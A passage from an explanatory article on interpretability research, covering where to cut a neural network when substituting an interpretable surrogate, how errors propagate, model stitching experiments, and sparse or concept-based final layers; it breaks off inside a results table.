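# Where to cut a neural network when replacing part of it with an interpretable surrogate

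## What it means to replace part of a network

A neural network is a chain of numerical operations whose settings, called weights, come from training on examples rather than from a programmer. A person can inspect every weight and still not know how the network arrives at an answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. In one of its methods, substitution, a researcher replaces part of a trained network with a simpler, more readable model and checks whether the whole network still works. If it does, the simpler model is a candidate explanation of the part it replaced. How good a candidate it is depends heavily on which part the researcher replaced.

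Some notation helps. A network that turns an input x into an output splits into a front, a segment and a back:

network(x) = back(segment(front(x)))

The segment is the part that comes out. Its stand-in is the surrogate, and the altered network is a hybrid:

hybrid(x) = back(surrogate(front(x)))

The front and back, the parts of the network before and after the replaced segment, keep their original weights. The cut is the choice of where the segment begins and ends. The interface consists of the activations (the intermediate numbers a network computes) that enter or leave the segment. A segment can also consist of separate parts. For example, a researcher may replace one kind of layer throughout a network, and the front of each later surrogate then contains the earlier ones.

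### Surrogates for whole networks

When the replaced segment is the whole network, with no front or back left, the surrogate is of an older kind. It is usually a small decision tree or a linear formula that maps inputs directly to answers, and it learns from the network's answers instead of the true ones. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, fitted trees of different sizes to a toy classifier and compared each tree with the classifier on a grid of points spanning the data. A tree five levels deep with seven leaves agreed with the classifier on 92 percent of the grid. Simplicity trades off against fidelity, because closer agreement tends to need a bigger tree, and a big enough tree is hard to read.

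The trade-off eases if the surrogate has to match the network only near one chosen input. Poyiadzi and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the size of that region. In one experiment they drew circles of different radii around an input, sampled 2,000 points inside each, and fitted a linear classifier to the network's outputs at those points. Agreement between the classifier and the network rose as the circle shrank. The explanation also changed, with the first input feature having a positive coefficient in the widest circle and a negative one in the narrower circles.

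In their survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, Vidal and Ferry (2026) describe simplicity as the usual practical proxy for transparency and warn that after-the-fact explanations, including surrogates, can mislead. They also discuss the Rashomon effect, Leo Breiman's term for the common situation in which many models predict almost equally well while relying on different features. A surrogate that gives the same answers as the network may therefore reach them in a different way.

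A surrogate for a segment narrows the task by covering less of the computation rather than fewer inputs. The rest of the network is unchanged and remains unexplained. The surrogate also faces a stricter comparison. A classifier's surrogate has to match one label per input, whereas a surrogate inside Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized language model from Meta, has to match a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. This makes it harder, though still possible, for the surrogate to produce the right output through a different computation from the original's.

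### Where a transformer can be cut

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. The sequence of these vectors as they pass up through the network is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, write one transformer block as two additions to the stream h (leaving out some rescaling steps):

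h′ = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention layer moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over the available positions, then adds a weighted mixture of information from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer handles each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that makes it much longer, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by another matrix that returns it to its original length. The entries of the longer vector are the layer's neurons. Every layer only adds to the stream, so the stream's value at any depth is the initial token vector plus the sum of the outputs of all earlier layers.

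One block thus offers at least four cuts.

| Segment | What crosses the cut going in | What crosses it coming out | What the surrogate has to reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole block | Residual stream at all positions | Updated stream at all positions | Both the traffic between positions and the processing at each |
| Attention layer | Residual stream at all positions | A vector to add at each position | Which positions supply information, and what they supply |
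| MLP layer | Residual stream at one position | A vector to add at that position | A fixed function from one vector to another |
| Neurons inside the MLP layer | The MLP layer's input at one position | Activations of the chosen neurons | When each neuron is active, and how strongly |

The MLP layer is the convenient part to replace because its surrogate can ignore all other token positions. Transcoders, which are wide models with few active features, usually target this layer and predict its output from its input. Replacing individual neurons keeps the most of the original network, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to describe briefly.

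The notation has to account for the additions because, when the segment is an MLP layer, the stream h′ also runs around it, and the back receives h′ as well as the segment's output. This bypass can also make a surrogate look better than it is. Most of the stream still gets through when an MLP layer is deleted, so a hybrid's good performance is weak evidence for the surrogate until researchers have checked how well the network performs with the layer deleted.

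### Four measures of a replacement

"The surrogate works" can mean at least four things, and a surrogate can do well on one and badly on another.

Local error compares the surrogate with the segment on the same input. Barez and colleagues give the common form, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

FVU = mean of ‖y − ŷ‖² ÷ mean of ‖y − ȳ‖²

Here y is the segment's output, ŷ is the surrogate's, and ȳ is the segment's average output over the data. An FVU of 0 means an exact match, and an FVU of 1 means the surrogate does no better than always outputting ȳ.

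Output fidelity is how closely the hybrid's final outputs match the original network's. A language model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Added loss measures how much the replacement increases the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives a lower probability to the token that actually came next. KL divergence compares the two networks' probabilities directly and is zero when they are identical. Top-token agreement measures how often both networks rank the same token first.

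The choice between these measures matters. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded most of the weights of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion weights, to four bits. This is a form of quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory and so alters a network slightly in many places at once. On C4, a collection of web text, loss rose by only 0.019, or 0.7 percent, yet the top-ranked token changed at 10.7 percent of positions. The measures also rank the three datasets tested differently. Loss rose most on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, which had the fewest changed top tokens (8.3 percent), while KL divergence was highest on Wikipedia text.

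Barez and colleagues recommend measuring loss recovery, the share of the increase in loss from deleting the segment that the surrogate reverses. This accounts for what the network can do without the segment. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.5 with the segment's output set to zero (zero ablation) and to 2.1 with the surrogate in place. The surrogate has recovered 80 percent of the increase caused by zero ablation. If zero ablation had raised the loss only to 2.11, the same loss of 2.1 with the surrogate would be a recovery of 9 percent.

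Researchers have no agreed measure of readability. The direct way to test it is with people. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's utility as how much more often people correctly predict the model's behaviour when they have the explanation. They also suggest measuring whether different readers interpret the same explanation alike. Such studies are slow, so researchers mostly use scores from a language model acting as judge, or count things such as active features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports both scores and counts for surrogates that replace all the MLP layers of a model. The largest surrogate for an 18-layer model used an average of 88 active features per token, out of 10 million. A low count means there is less to read, but a person may still be unable to say what each feature means.

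Mechanistic faithfulness is the degree to which the surrogate reaches its output by the same intermediate steps as the segment. Comparing outputs cannot establish this, because different steps can give the same result. For example, a segment that adds two numbers and a surrogate that multiplies them both turn (2, 2) into 4, but given (3, 2) they produce 5 and 6. The test is therefore to disturb both systems in the same way and compare the effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this with a version of their hybrid to which they had added back every reconstruction error on a given prompt, so that its internal activations and outputs matched the original's exactly on that prompt. The two networks still responded differently to disturbances. One layer after a disturbance, the changes in the two networks pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction),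 with a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The gap widened considerably over further layers.

### Why position matters

Local error and output fidelity come apart because the back stands between them. Suppose the segment's output is s and the surrogate misses it by a small vector e. The back then receives s + e, and the standard first-order approximation from calculus gives

back(s + e) ≈ back(s) + J·e

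where J is the Jacobian of the back, the matrix of derivatives that says how much each output moves when each input moves slightly. With several replaced layers, each error passes through everything downstream of its own layer, and to first order the effects add up:

output change ≈ sum over replaced layers of (downstream Jacobian × local error)

The approach is not specific to transformers. *Measuring Model Complexity of Neural Networks with Curve Activation Functions* (2020) tracks approximation errors through a network layer by layer in the same way, and uses a remainder term for what the linear approximation misses.

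The effect of a surrogate's error on the network's result depends on the error's direction as well as its size. Suppose a segment outputs (3, 4) on some input, and the back of the network returns only the first coordinate, 3. A surrogate that outputs (3, 5) has an error of (0, 1) and leaves the result at 3, while one that outputs (4, 4) has an error of (1, 0) and raises the result to 4, an increase of a third. The local error is the same for both surrogates, since each output is a distance of 1 from a correct vector of length 5, or 4 percent in squared terms.

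Real networks show a milder version of this. In the quantized Qwen3-32B, the vector at the end of the last block was off by roughly a quarter of its length on average, but accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 percentage points. Chen and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the geometry of the final matrix, which turns that vector into token scores and weakens the effect of the error, especially for the highest-ranked tokens.

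The effect of an error also depends on how many layers follow it. Suppose each later layer multiplies an error by 1.1. An error made ten layers from the end is 1.1¹⁰ = 2.59 times larger at the output, and one made two layers from the end is 1.21 times larger, so the same local error has about twice the effect at the earlier cut. If each layer instead multiplied the error by 0.9, the earlier error would shrink to 0.35 of its original size and the later one to 0.81, so the later cut would have the larger effect.

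When many layers are replaced, the total error also depends on whether their individual errors add or cancel. For example, suppose errors of size 1 are introduced at each distance from one to ten layers from the end, and each grows by the same factor of 1.1 per layer. If all ten point the same way at the end, the total is 17.5. If they are at right angles to one another, it is 5.7, and it can be smaller still if some oppose others.

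### What trained networks do to errors

Theory alone gives only an upper bound on how much an error will grow. *Activation Sensitivity as a Unifying Principle for Post-Training Quantization* (2026) proves a bound in which an error in an early block grows by a factor of 1 + K at every later block, where K limits how strongly that block can respond to a change in its input. The example above corresponds to K = 0.1. Since 1 + K is never less than 1, a bound of this form cannot account for errors that shrink. It can also be very loose. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) replaced several matrices in a model with simpler approximations and assumed the worst about how their small errors would combine. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error.

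Measurements suggest that networks learn to damp disturbances during training. Chen and colleagues quantized Qwen3-32B twice, once with its trained weights and once with random ones. The rounding was about equally accurate, but the final error was 5.5 times larger in the random network. In the trained network, the new error at each block tended to point against the error carried over from earlier blocks. Over the first 48 of 64 blocks, this opposition cancelled about half of the squared error that the new errors would otherwise have contributed. When the researchers removed the opposition in blocks 17 to 48, the final relative error rose by a factor of 2.94.

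A likely source of the damping can be seen in unaltered networks. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven families of language models, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The effect was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models. Where it occurs, a surrogate for a single layer has to reproduce material that the next layer will erase, while a surrogate that spans both layers avoids some of that work.

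Damping favours early cuts, because an early error has more layers left to correct it. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports this pattern for computing faults injected into different blocks of three language models. Later computation partly repaired faults in early and middle blocks, but faults in the final blocks had too few layers after them and passed almost directly into the answer. However, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, found errors that shrank, persisted or grew as they passed through the layers. In larger models, each layer introduced smaller errors, and the errors grew less. At three bits per weight, the smallest Qwen3 model they tested (0.6 billion weights) kept 31 percent of its benchmark performance and the largest (14 billion) kept 88 percent. There is therefore no general rule for whether early or late cuts do more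 damage, and the effect has to be measured on the network in question.

These results may not fully apply to surrogates. Four-bit rounding leaves each weight matrix very close to the original, and its errors have little to do with meaning. A surrogate's errors are often larger and more systematic, such as when it has no feature for a rare concept. The first-order formula also becomes less accurate as errors grow. For example, a neuron that outputs zero until its input crosses a threshold has a derivative of zero below that threshold, so the Jacobian predicts no effect from any disturbance, even one large enough to switch the neuron on.

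### Inputs the parts never had in training

The back of a hybrid network receives activations that the original front and segment would not have produced. It was trained only on the original network's activations, so it is not guaranteed to behave sensibly on others. This is the off-distribution problem. With a single surrogate, it affects only the back, because the front is unchanged and so, on any given text, the surrogate receives exactly the inputs that the segment would have received.

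With several surrogates in sequence, the later ones have the problem too. Researchers normally fit each surrogate on activations recorded from the original network, then run it on activations from the hybrid. Let h be the original input to some later segment and d the drift that earlier surrogates have caused. The total error at that point splits exactly into two parts:

surrogate(h + d) − segment(h) = [surrogate(h) − segment(h)] + [surrogate(h + d) − surrogate(h)]

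The left-hand bracket is the local error, measured on clean inputs. The right-hand bracket is how the surrogate's output changes in response to drift, and a test on clean inputs gives no information about it. Suppose a segment squares its input and receives inputs between 0.9 and 1.1 in the original network, and the surrogate is the straight line 2x − 1. Within that range, the surrogate is off by at most 0.01. If drift pushes the input to 1.5, the segment would output 2.25 but the surrogate would output 2, an error of 0.25, which is 25 times the largest error within the original range.

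Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their hybrid runs on "off-distribution" inputs and that its errors can compound across layers. In the 18-layer model, the largest surrogate had a normalised local error of about 11.5 percent, averaged over layers, yet the hybrid's top token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. Part of that shortfall arises because the researchers excluded easy prompts, on which the original was more than 80 percent confident. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 10.7 percent of changed tokens in the quantized Qwen model, which covers both easy and hard positions.

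One remedy is to fit the surrogates in order, giving each one the hybrid's drifted activations as input and the original network's output as its target. Each surrogate then learns to compensate for the errors of those before it. Quantization researchers have used this method under several names. *When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) shows that whether it is guaranteed to reduce the whole network's error depends on how the inherited error and the new error are correlated, so a better fit at every layer does not guarantee a better final output.

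Fitting a surrogate on drifted inputs also creates a problem for interpretability. The surrogate mixes the segment's function with corrections, absent from the original segment, for earlier surrogates' errors. Output fidelity may well improve while the surrogate becomes a less accurate description of the part it replaced.

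## Joining the front of one trained network to the back of another

In model stitching, a researcher replaces the front of one trained network, B, with the front of another, A, and checks whether the combination can still perform B's task. A's front serves as the surrogate, but it is as hard to interpret as the part it replaces, so stitching explains nothing by itself. It was originally used to test whether two networks had learned similar internal representations. It is relevant here because it involves a single cut and because researchers have repeatedly misinterpreted what a successful join means.

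The procedure is short:

1. Train A and B separately, then freeze their weights.
2. Choose a layer in each. Keep A up to its chosen layer and B after its chosen layer.
3. Put a small connecting layer between the two halves and train only that layer.
4. Compare the joined network's accuracy on new data with B's own accuracy.

As a formula:

stitched(x) = back_B(connector(front_A(x)))

The segment being replaced is B's front, and the surrogate is A's front plus the connector. If B scores 90 percent and the joined network scores 87 percent, the stitching penalty is 3 percentage points and the relative accuracy is 87 ÷ 90, or about 97 percent.

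The connector is necessary because networks trained from different random weights have similar features in different places. For example, the feature that activates neuron 5 in A may activate neuron 212 in B. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* and found that passing A's activations to B unchanged gave an error above 99 percent.

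The connector also has to be weak, or it could learn the task itself. Researchers usually restrict it to an affine map, connector(z) = Mz + b, where M is a matrix and b is a vector. A convolutional network keeps a vector of numbers, called channels, for each position in an image. The same M and b apply at every position, so the connector can mix channels but cannot move information across the image. In a transformer, the same map applies to every token. With 64 channels on each side, the connector has 64 × 64 + 64 = 4,160 trainable numbers. Stricter versions allow M only to reorder or rotate the activations.

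### Results at corresponding layers

Lenc and Vedaldi used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, as B. They took A's front from three similar networks, which had learned from ImageNet (photographs of objects), from Places (photographs of scenes) or from both. AlexNet's own error on ImageNet was 43 percent. The joined networks had these errors:

| Junction after | Front from ImageNet | Front from Places | Front from both |
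|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional layer 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Convolutional layer 2 | 46% | 47% | 46% |
| Convolutional layer 3 | 46% | 50% | 47% |
| Convolutional layer 4 | 46% | 54% | 49% |
| Convolutional layer 5 | 50% | 65% | 52% |

The first layer was fully interchangeable, whatever data it was trained on. Joining the networks at deeper layers reduced performance more, especially when the front had been trained only on scenes. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that early layers are generic and later ones are more specific to a task.

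In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) found that joining two networks with the same task and design barely reduces accuracy, whatever the depth of the join. They trained pairs of image classifiers from different random weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and joined each pair at many layers. The error rose by at most about 3 percentage points. Fronts trained on ImageNet without labels also worked with the back of a network trained with labels, raising the error by up to 5 points. Some joined networks were more accurate than the network that supplied the back, as when a front trained on 25,000 images replaced the front of a network trained on 10,000. Bansal and colleagues took these results as support for the "Anna Karenina" scenario, in which all successful networks learn roughly the same representations.

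In a control, A's front had random, untrained weights. Deep junctions failed badly, which suggests that the connector was too weak to learn the task alone. But the penalty was low at the earliest layers even with a random front. Success at a shallow junction is therefore little evidence of a shared representation, because the back still has nearly all its layers and a short random front destroys little of the image.

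### Joining late layers to early ones

All these experiments joined corresponding layers. If stitching measures similarity, a layer in A should fit its counterpart in B and perhaps a neighbour or two, but not distant layers. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues tested this on 16 small image classifiers of 10 to 18 layers. For every ordered pair of networks, they joined each block of the first to each block of the second, resizing the activations where necessary.

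A join worked if the layer from the first network, A, was at least as far through its network as the layer from the second, B, was through its own. For example, a front ending 80 percent of the way through A could feed a back starting 20 percent of the way through B. Such late-to-early joins often had accuracy near 90 percent, even when the two layers were far apart. Joining an early layer of A to a late layer of B usually failed. When random networks replaced the trained ones, most joins had low accuracy, so the connectors were not simply learning the task.

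Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. The late layers might still contain most of the information that an early layer needs, or at least the image's class, which is all that the test requires. Or the connector might be "hacking" the back by feeding it activations that are unlike its normal inputs but still produce the right label. They compared the connector's outputs with B's normal activations and found the expected differences, but the differences were not large or consistent enough to decide between the two explanations.

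### Two ways to train the connector

The second explanation depends on how the connector learns. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared two objectives:

Task loss matching: minimise loss(back_B(connector(front_A(x))), label)

Direct matching: minimise ‖connector(front_A(x)) − front_B(x)‖

Task loss matching scores only the final output, comparing it with either the true label or B's own output. Direct matching scores only how close the activations are to those B's front would have produced. In the terms of the previous section, the first maximises output fidelity and the second minimises local error.

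Minimizing task loss and directly matching the output of B's front can produce very different connectors. Suppose B's front produces two numbers. The first is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the second varies between −5 and 5 with the brightness of the picture. B's back uses only the first, and becomes more confident as that number moves away from zero. Task loss therefore keeps falling as the connector's outputs grow, even to (100, 0) for cats and (−100, 0) for dogs, which B's front never produces. Direct matching would avoid these values. But if the connector can carry only one of the two numbers, direct matching keeps brightness, because it varies more, and loses the distinction between cats and dogs.

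Csiszárik and colleagues found both effects in real networks. Direct matching worked at many layers, but at several others it destroyed accuracy while task loss matching succeeded. The gap between the two methods was also clear when they limited the connector to 4, 8 or 16 independent directions. When they started from the best direct match and continued training on task loss, accuracy rose but the match to B's activations got worse.

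In another experiment, they joined a network to itself with a connector that initially changed nothing. They then trained the connector to keep accuracy high while lowering CKA, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. CKA fell below 0.7 with essentially no change in accuracy, whereas it averaged 0.92 for joins between separately trained networks of the same general type. The back of a network can evidently give the right answers from activations quite unlike those from its own front.

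Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, turned this into a test of the two objectives. They trained ten networks of each of two designs on CIFAR-10: ResNet-18, a convolutional network with eight blocks, and a small vision transformer with twelve. For each block they asked which block came out as most similar. Within one network the answer should be the block itself, and between two networks of the same design it should be the corresponding block. The percentages of correct answers were:

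| Measure of similarity | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Counterpart, ResNet | Counterpart, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after task loss matching | 64 | 24 | 35 | 10 |
| Accuracy after direct matching | 100 | 100 | 66 | 12 |
| Distance after direct matching | 100 | 100 | 93 | 25 |
| CKA | 100 | 100 | 96 | 35 |
| Random guess | 12.5 | 8.3 | 12.5 | 8.3 |

Task loss matching often rated a different block as more similar to a given block than that block was to itself. Direct matching almost automatically avoids this error, because a connector that changes nothing gives a distance of zero. Its advantage in identifying counterparts is more informative, though it holds mainly for the ResNet. No method identified counterparts reliably in the transformers.

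Balogh and Jelasity then trained detectors to tell B's normal activations from abnormal ones. In most cases, the detectors could completely separate normal activations from the outputs of a connector trained with task loss matching, even though the joined networks were accurate. This is an unusual form of the off-distribution problem, because training itself pushes the connector to produce unfamiliar inputs. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the detectors classified its outputs as normal. These results support the hacking explanation that Hernandez and colleagues could not confirm.

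Balogh and Jelasity still consider a failure of task loss matching useful evidence that two representations are *not* compatible, since training could lower the loss in any way the connector allowed. This holds only if training didn't miss a better connector. Csiszárik and colleagues report that training from random starting values sometimes got stuck at a poor one.

### Successful joins between unrelated networks

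Normal-looking activations would not show that the two networks use the same cues either, because networks can sort the same images into the same classes by different cues. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) deliberately trained two networks to rely on different cues. One learned to recognise handwritten digits against randomly coloured backgrounds, so only shape was useful. The other learned to recognise the background colour, which did not require using the digit. They joined the front of the colour network to the back of the digit network, using images in which each digit always had its own colour. At every layer they tried, the joined network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

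The colour network's front might still have let some shape information through, so Smith and colleagues trained and tested the connector on plain coloured images with no digits. The back had learned only from grey digits. The digit network scored 99 percent on its own task, and the joined network scored 100 percent on colours at every junction. The connector had learned to translate each colour into activations that the back labels as a particular digit.

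Smith and colleagues then replaced the front with random vectors grouped into clusters, one per class. They fed these vectors into the later layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which scores 76 percent on real photographs. Accuracy was 4 percent when the vectors entered before the second block, 97 percent before the third and 100 percent at every later junction. They conclude that joins succeed largely because the front's activations are already well clustered by class. As this explanation predicts, accuracy fell when they added noise that blurred the clusters. The explanation also fits the triangle of successes that Hernandez and colleagues found, since later layers tend to separate the classes more cleanly.

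The experiments without digits or photographs depart from the usual protocol, because the connector learns a task that B was never trained on. They show that a good join is not enough to infer a shared representation, though they are not evidence that the networks Bansal and colleagues joined were different inside. Smith and colleagues also dispute that a gain in accuracy identifies the better front. Joining the digit network to the colour network raised accuracy at some layers in both directions, and each front cannot be better than the other. Even joining the digit network to itself through a trained connector raised its accuracy on the coloured digits, so the connector itself was contributing to the gain.

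A good join shows that A's activations, after an affine adjustment, contain enough information for B's back to produce the right outputs, but not that the two fronts use the same evidence or perform the same computation.

### A test that includes what the front ignores

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a fix based on the idea that two networks relying on the same cues should also ignore the same differences between inputs. They take an ordinary image x and a second image x′ made of random noise, then adjust the pixels of x′ until A's front produces almost the same activations for both. B may treat x′ as the same object as x or as meaningless noise.

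The researchers train the connector on these artificial images, using B's own response to each one as the target, and test it on ordinary images. Because front_A(x′) ≈ front_A(x), the connector in effect learns

back_B(connector(front_A(x))) ≈ B(x′)

The connector learns to reproduce B's response to x′, so the joined network works if B responds to x′ as it does to x. If B responds to x′ as it would to noise, the connector learns that response instead, and the joined network fails on real images. The targets have to come from B, because a connector trained on the true labels never learns how B responds to x′, and the test reverts to ordinary stitching.

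In one experiment, A was trained on CIFAR-10 images containing a coloured pixel that indicated the class, while B was trained on normal images. Standard stitching showed high agreement in the deep layers under every objective, including direct matching. Under the new test, agreement fell quickly to chance with depth. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights lost much less agreement. Standard stitching also allowed connectors to exploit coloured pixels that neither network had seen in training, and the new test largely prevented this.

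Athanasiadis and colleagues also tried a third objective, which matches B's activations at every layer from the junction up to the one before the output. It generally gave higher agreement than direct matching, but no objective was best for every design. Objectives that achieve closer agreement also tend to leave more room for unintended cues. The evidence comes only from image classifiers, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has an independent measure of functional similarity to check the results against.

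### Stitching language models

The same method works on the residual streams of language models, with larger losses. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined a smaller and a larger model from each of three families. They used direct matching, which avoids the cost of running training through the back half of a model, and added a penalty that encouraged the upward and downward connectors to undo each other. The losses on web text were:

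| Smaller and larger model | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller front, larger back | Larger front, smaller back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Every joined model did worse than both of the models it was made from. The largest rise in loss over the model that supplied the back was 0.92, for the Gemma pair with the smaller front, compared with 0.019 for the four-bit rounding of Qwen3-32B. A rise of 0.92 means the probability the joined model gave the correct next token was lower by a factor of about 2.5 (geometric mean).

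Chen, Merullo and colleagues read the results as support for a weak form of universality, in which models trained on the same data share many features. Their tests of individual features gave more mixed results. They took directions in activation space that make a Gemma model answer in a particular language, passed them through the connector and added them to the other model. For some languages this worked about as well as a direction computed in the other model itself, but for others it hardly worked, a difference that an average loss does not show.

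The choice of junction matters here too. *KLAS* (2026) joins the lower blocks of Llama 3.2 1B to the upper blocks of the 3B version. It selects the junction by comparing the next-token predictions that simple linear readouts give at each layer. On a question-answering test, the resulting 1.4-billion-weight model scored 0.593 for word overlap with the reference answers, slightly higher than the 0.576 scored by a 1.6-billion-weight model whose junction was chosen by layer count.

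Two versions of the same model can sometimes be joined without an adapter. *Represented but misread* (2026) takes a language model before and after post-training (the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) and joins the lower layers of each version to the upper layers of the other. Both versions start from the same weights, so activations can pass between them unchanged. Swapping the early layers was enough to transfer a difference in how the two versions judged texts. The paper points out that the early layers may not compute this difference, and may only supply something that the later layers turn into a different judgement. Even without an adapter, a successful swap shows which layers are enough to transfer an effect, but not necessarily where the effect arises.

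### When the adapter does the work

Interpretable surrogates often need adapters too. A readable rule might output a single number, which an adapter must convert into the vector of 4,096 numbers that the back of the network expects. If the researcher trains the adapter on the network's final answer, it can hide a poor surrogate, just as a connector can hide a mismatched front.

Smith and colleagues cut a digit classifier in two, froze both halves and rejoined them with a connector. They trained the connector with every label shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. The joined network learned the shift, especially when the junction was later in the network. Neither frozen half had ever learned the shift, so the connector must have supplied it.

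The algebra explains why even a small adapter is not neutral. If the back begins with a matrix W and nothing bypasses it, then

W(Mz + b) = (WM)z + Wb

The adapter is equivalent to changing the first weights of the back, so training it is a limited form of fine-tuning. The back of the hybrid is then no longer quite the original.

Unlimited fine-tuning can hide much more. Bansal and colleagues froze the front of an untrained 164-layer network and retrained all the layers after it. The retrained layers learned to compensate for the random ones, so random layers could look as good as trained ones when judged by accuracy. The same concern applies whenever researchers retrain a network around a surrogate, as in the physics case below.

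Training the same adapter with a random surrogate in place of the real one can limit the problem by providing a baseline. If the hybrid scores 95 percent with the real surrogate and 93 percent with the random one, only about 2 points can be attributed to the surrogate. The clustered noise suggests a harder comparison, which replaces the surrogate's output with one arbitrary vector per class. If that does as well as the surrogate, the test has measured only whether the class gets through. Fitting the adapter to the segment's recorded activations, and reporting the remaining mismatch alongside accuracy, makes it even harder for a bad surrogate to pass.

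## Replacing only the final classifier

A trained classifier usually ends in a single linear layer. Everything before that layer, the feature extractor, turns the input into a vector of numbers called features, and the last layer multiplies the vector by a matrix to get one score per class. The latest possible cut falls between the two:

hybrid(x) = surrogate(features(x))

No layers follow the surrogate, so none can amplify its errors or respond badly to unfamiliar activations, and its local error is also the error in the network's output. However, this approach leaves almost all of the network's computation unexplained.

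Even the last layer can be too big for a person to read. In the image classifier ResNet-50, this layer computes each of the 1,000 ImageNet class scores from 2,048 features, so it has about two million weights.

### A sparse final layer

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the features and fitted a new linear layer that ignores most of them. Their method, the elastic net, minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on the weights. For N examples with features xᵢ and targets yᵢ, the version that predicts a single number is

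minimise (1/2N) Σ (xᵢ·β + β₀ − yᵢ)² + λ[α Σ|βⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σβⱼ²]

where β holds the weights and β₀ is a constant. With classes, a classification loss takes the place of the squared error. The penalty on absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero, while the penalty on squares keeps the others small. The number α sets the balance between the two penalties, and λ sets their overall strength. Wong and colleagues solved the problem for a series of values of λ and chose the sparsest layer whose validation accuracy was within 5 percent of the best.

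With only 20 to 30 features per class, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.03 to 72.24 percent. It fell more on a ten-class scene dataset, from 83.3 to 77.4 percent, but rose from 72.7 to 77.1 percent for detecting insulting comments.

Reading the largest weights of the original layer would have explained its predictions less well, because that layer relies more on features with smaller weights. With only the ten most heavily weighted features per class, the original ImageNet layer scored 58 percent and the sparse layer 70 percent. Without those ten features, the original layer scored 55 percent and the sparse layer 11 percent.

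Wong and colleagues also tested readability on people. They showed annotators pictures of five features that a layer used for an unnamed class, along with their weights, and asked which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. Annotators were right 63 percent of the time for the sparse layer and 36 percent for the original, while random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

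The elastic net may not find the best small set of features. Finding that set is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, although Vidal and Ferry describe exact solvers that now handle some regression problems with up to 100,000 features. The sparse layer is also trained on the true labels rather than the old layer's predictions, so the two can have similar accuracy without agreeing on individual images. Two layers with accuracies of 74.03 and 72.24 percent could agree on anywhere from 46 to 98 percent of images.

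This matters when a researcher uses the sparse layer to diagnose the original. Wong and colleagues examined a comment classifier that its developers had trained not to treat mentions of religion or nationality as signs of toxicity. The sparse layer treated such words as evidence *against* toxicity, and adding "christianity" to some toxic comments made the model classify them as non-toxic. That test used the model with the sparse layer, so it did not measure how strongly the original classifier has the same fault.

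### Scores for named concepts

A sparse layer leaves fewer features to interpret, but their meanings are still unclear. A concept bottleneck model instead scores human-named concepts, such as "striped" or "curved beak", and predicts the class from those scores alone. Early versions needed concept labels for every training image. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) removed that requirement by adding the bottleneck to an already trained network.

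For each concept, they took 50 pairs of images with and without it, usually from another dataset, and fitted a linear boundary between the two sets of features. The vector cᵢ at right angles to the boundary is the concept's direction. The concept's score for a new image is

scoreᵢ(x) = features(x)·cᵢ ÷ ‖cᵢ‖²

For example, if an image has features (3, 4) and two concepts have directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), the scores are 7 ÷ 2 = 3.5 and −1 ÷ 2 = −0.5. A sparse linear layer then predicts the class from the scores.

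Where the concepts were not enough, Yuksekgonul and colleagues froze this model and added a residual correction, a second linear layer that reads the features directly:

class scores = W·(concept scores) + R·features(x) + constants

The table gives accuracy in percent, except for the skin-lesion tasks. Those use AUROC, a measure of ranking on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | Concepts and residual |
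|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects, 10 classes) | 88.8 | 77.7 | 87.1 |
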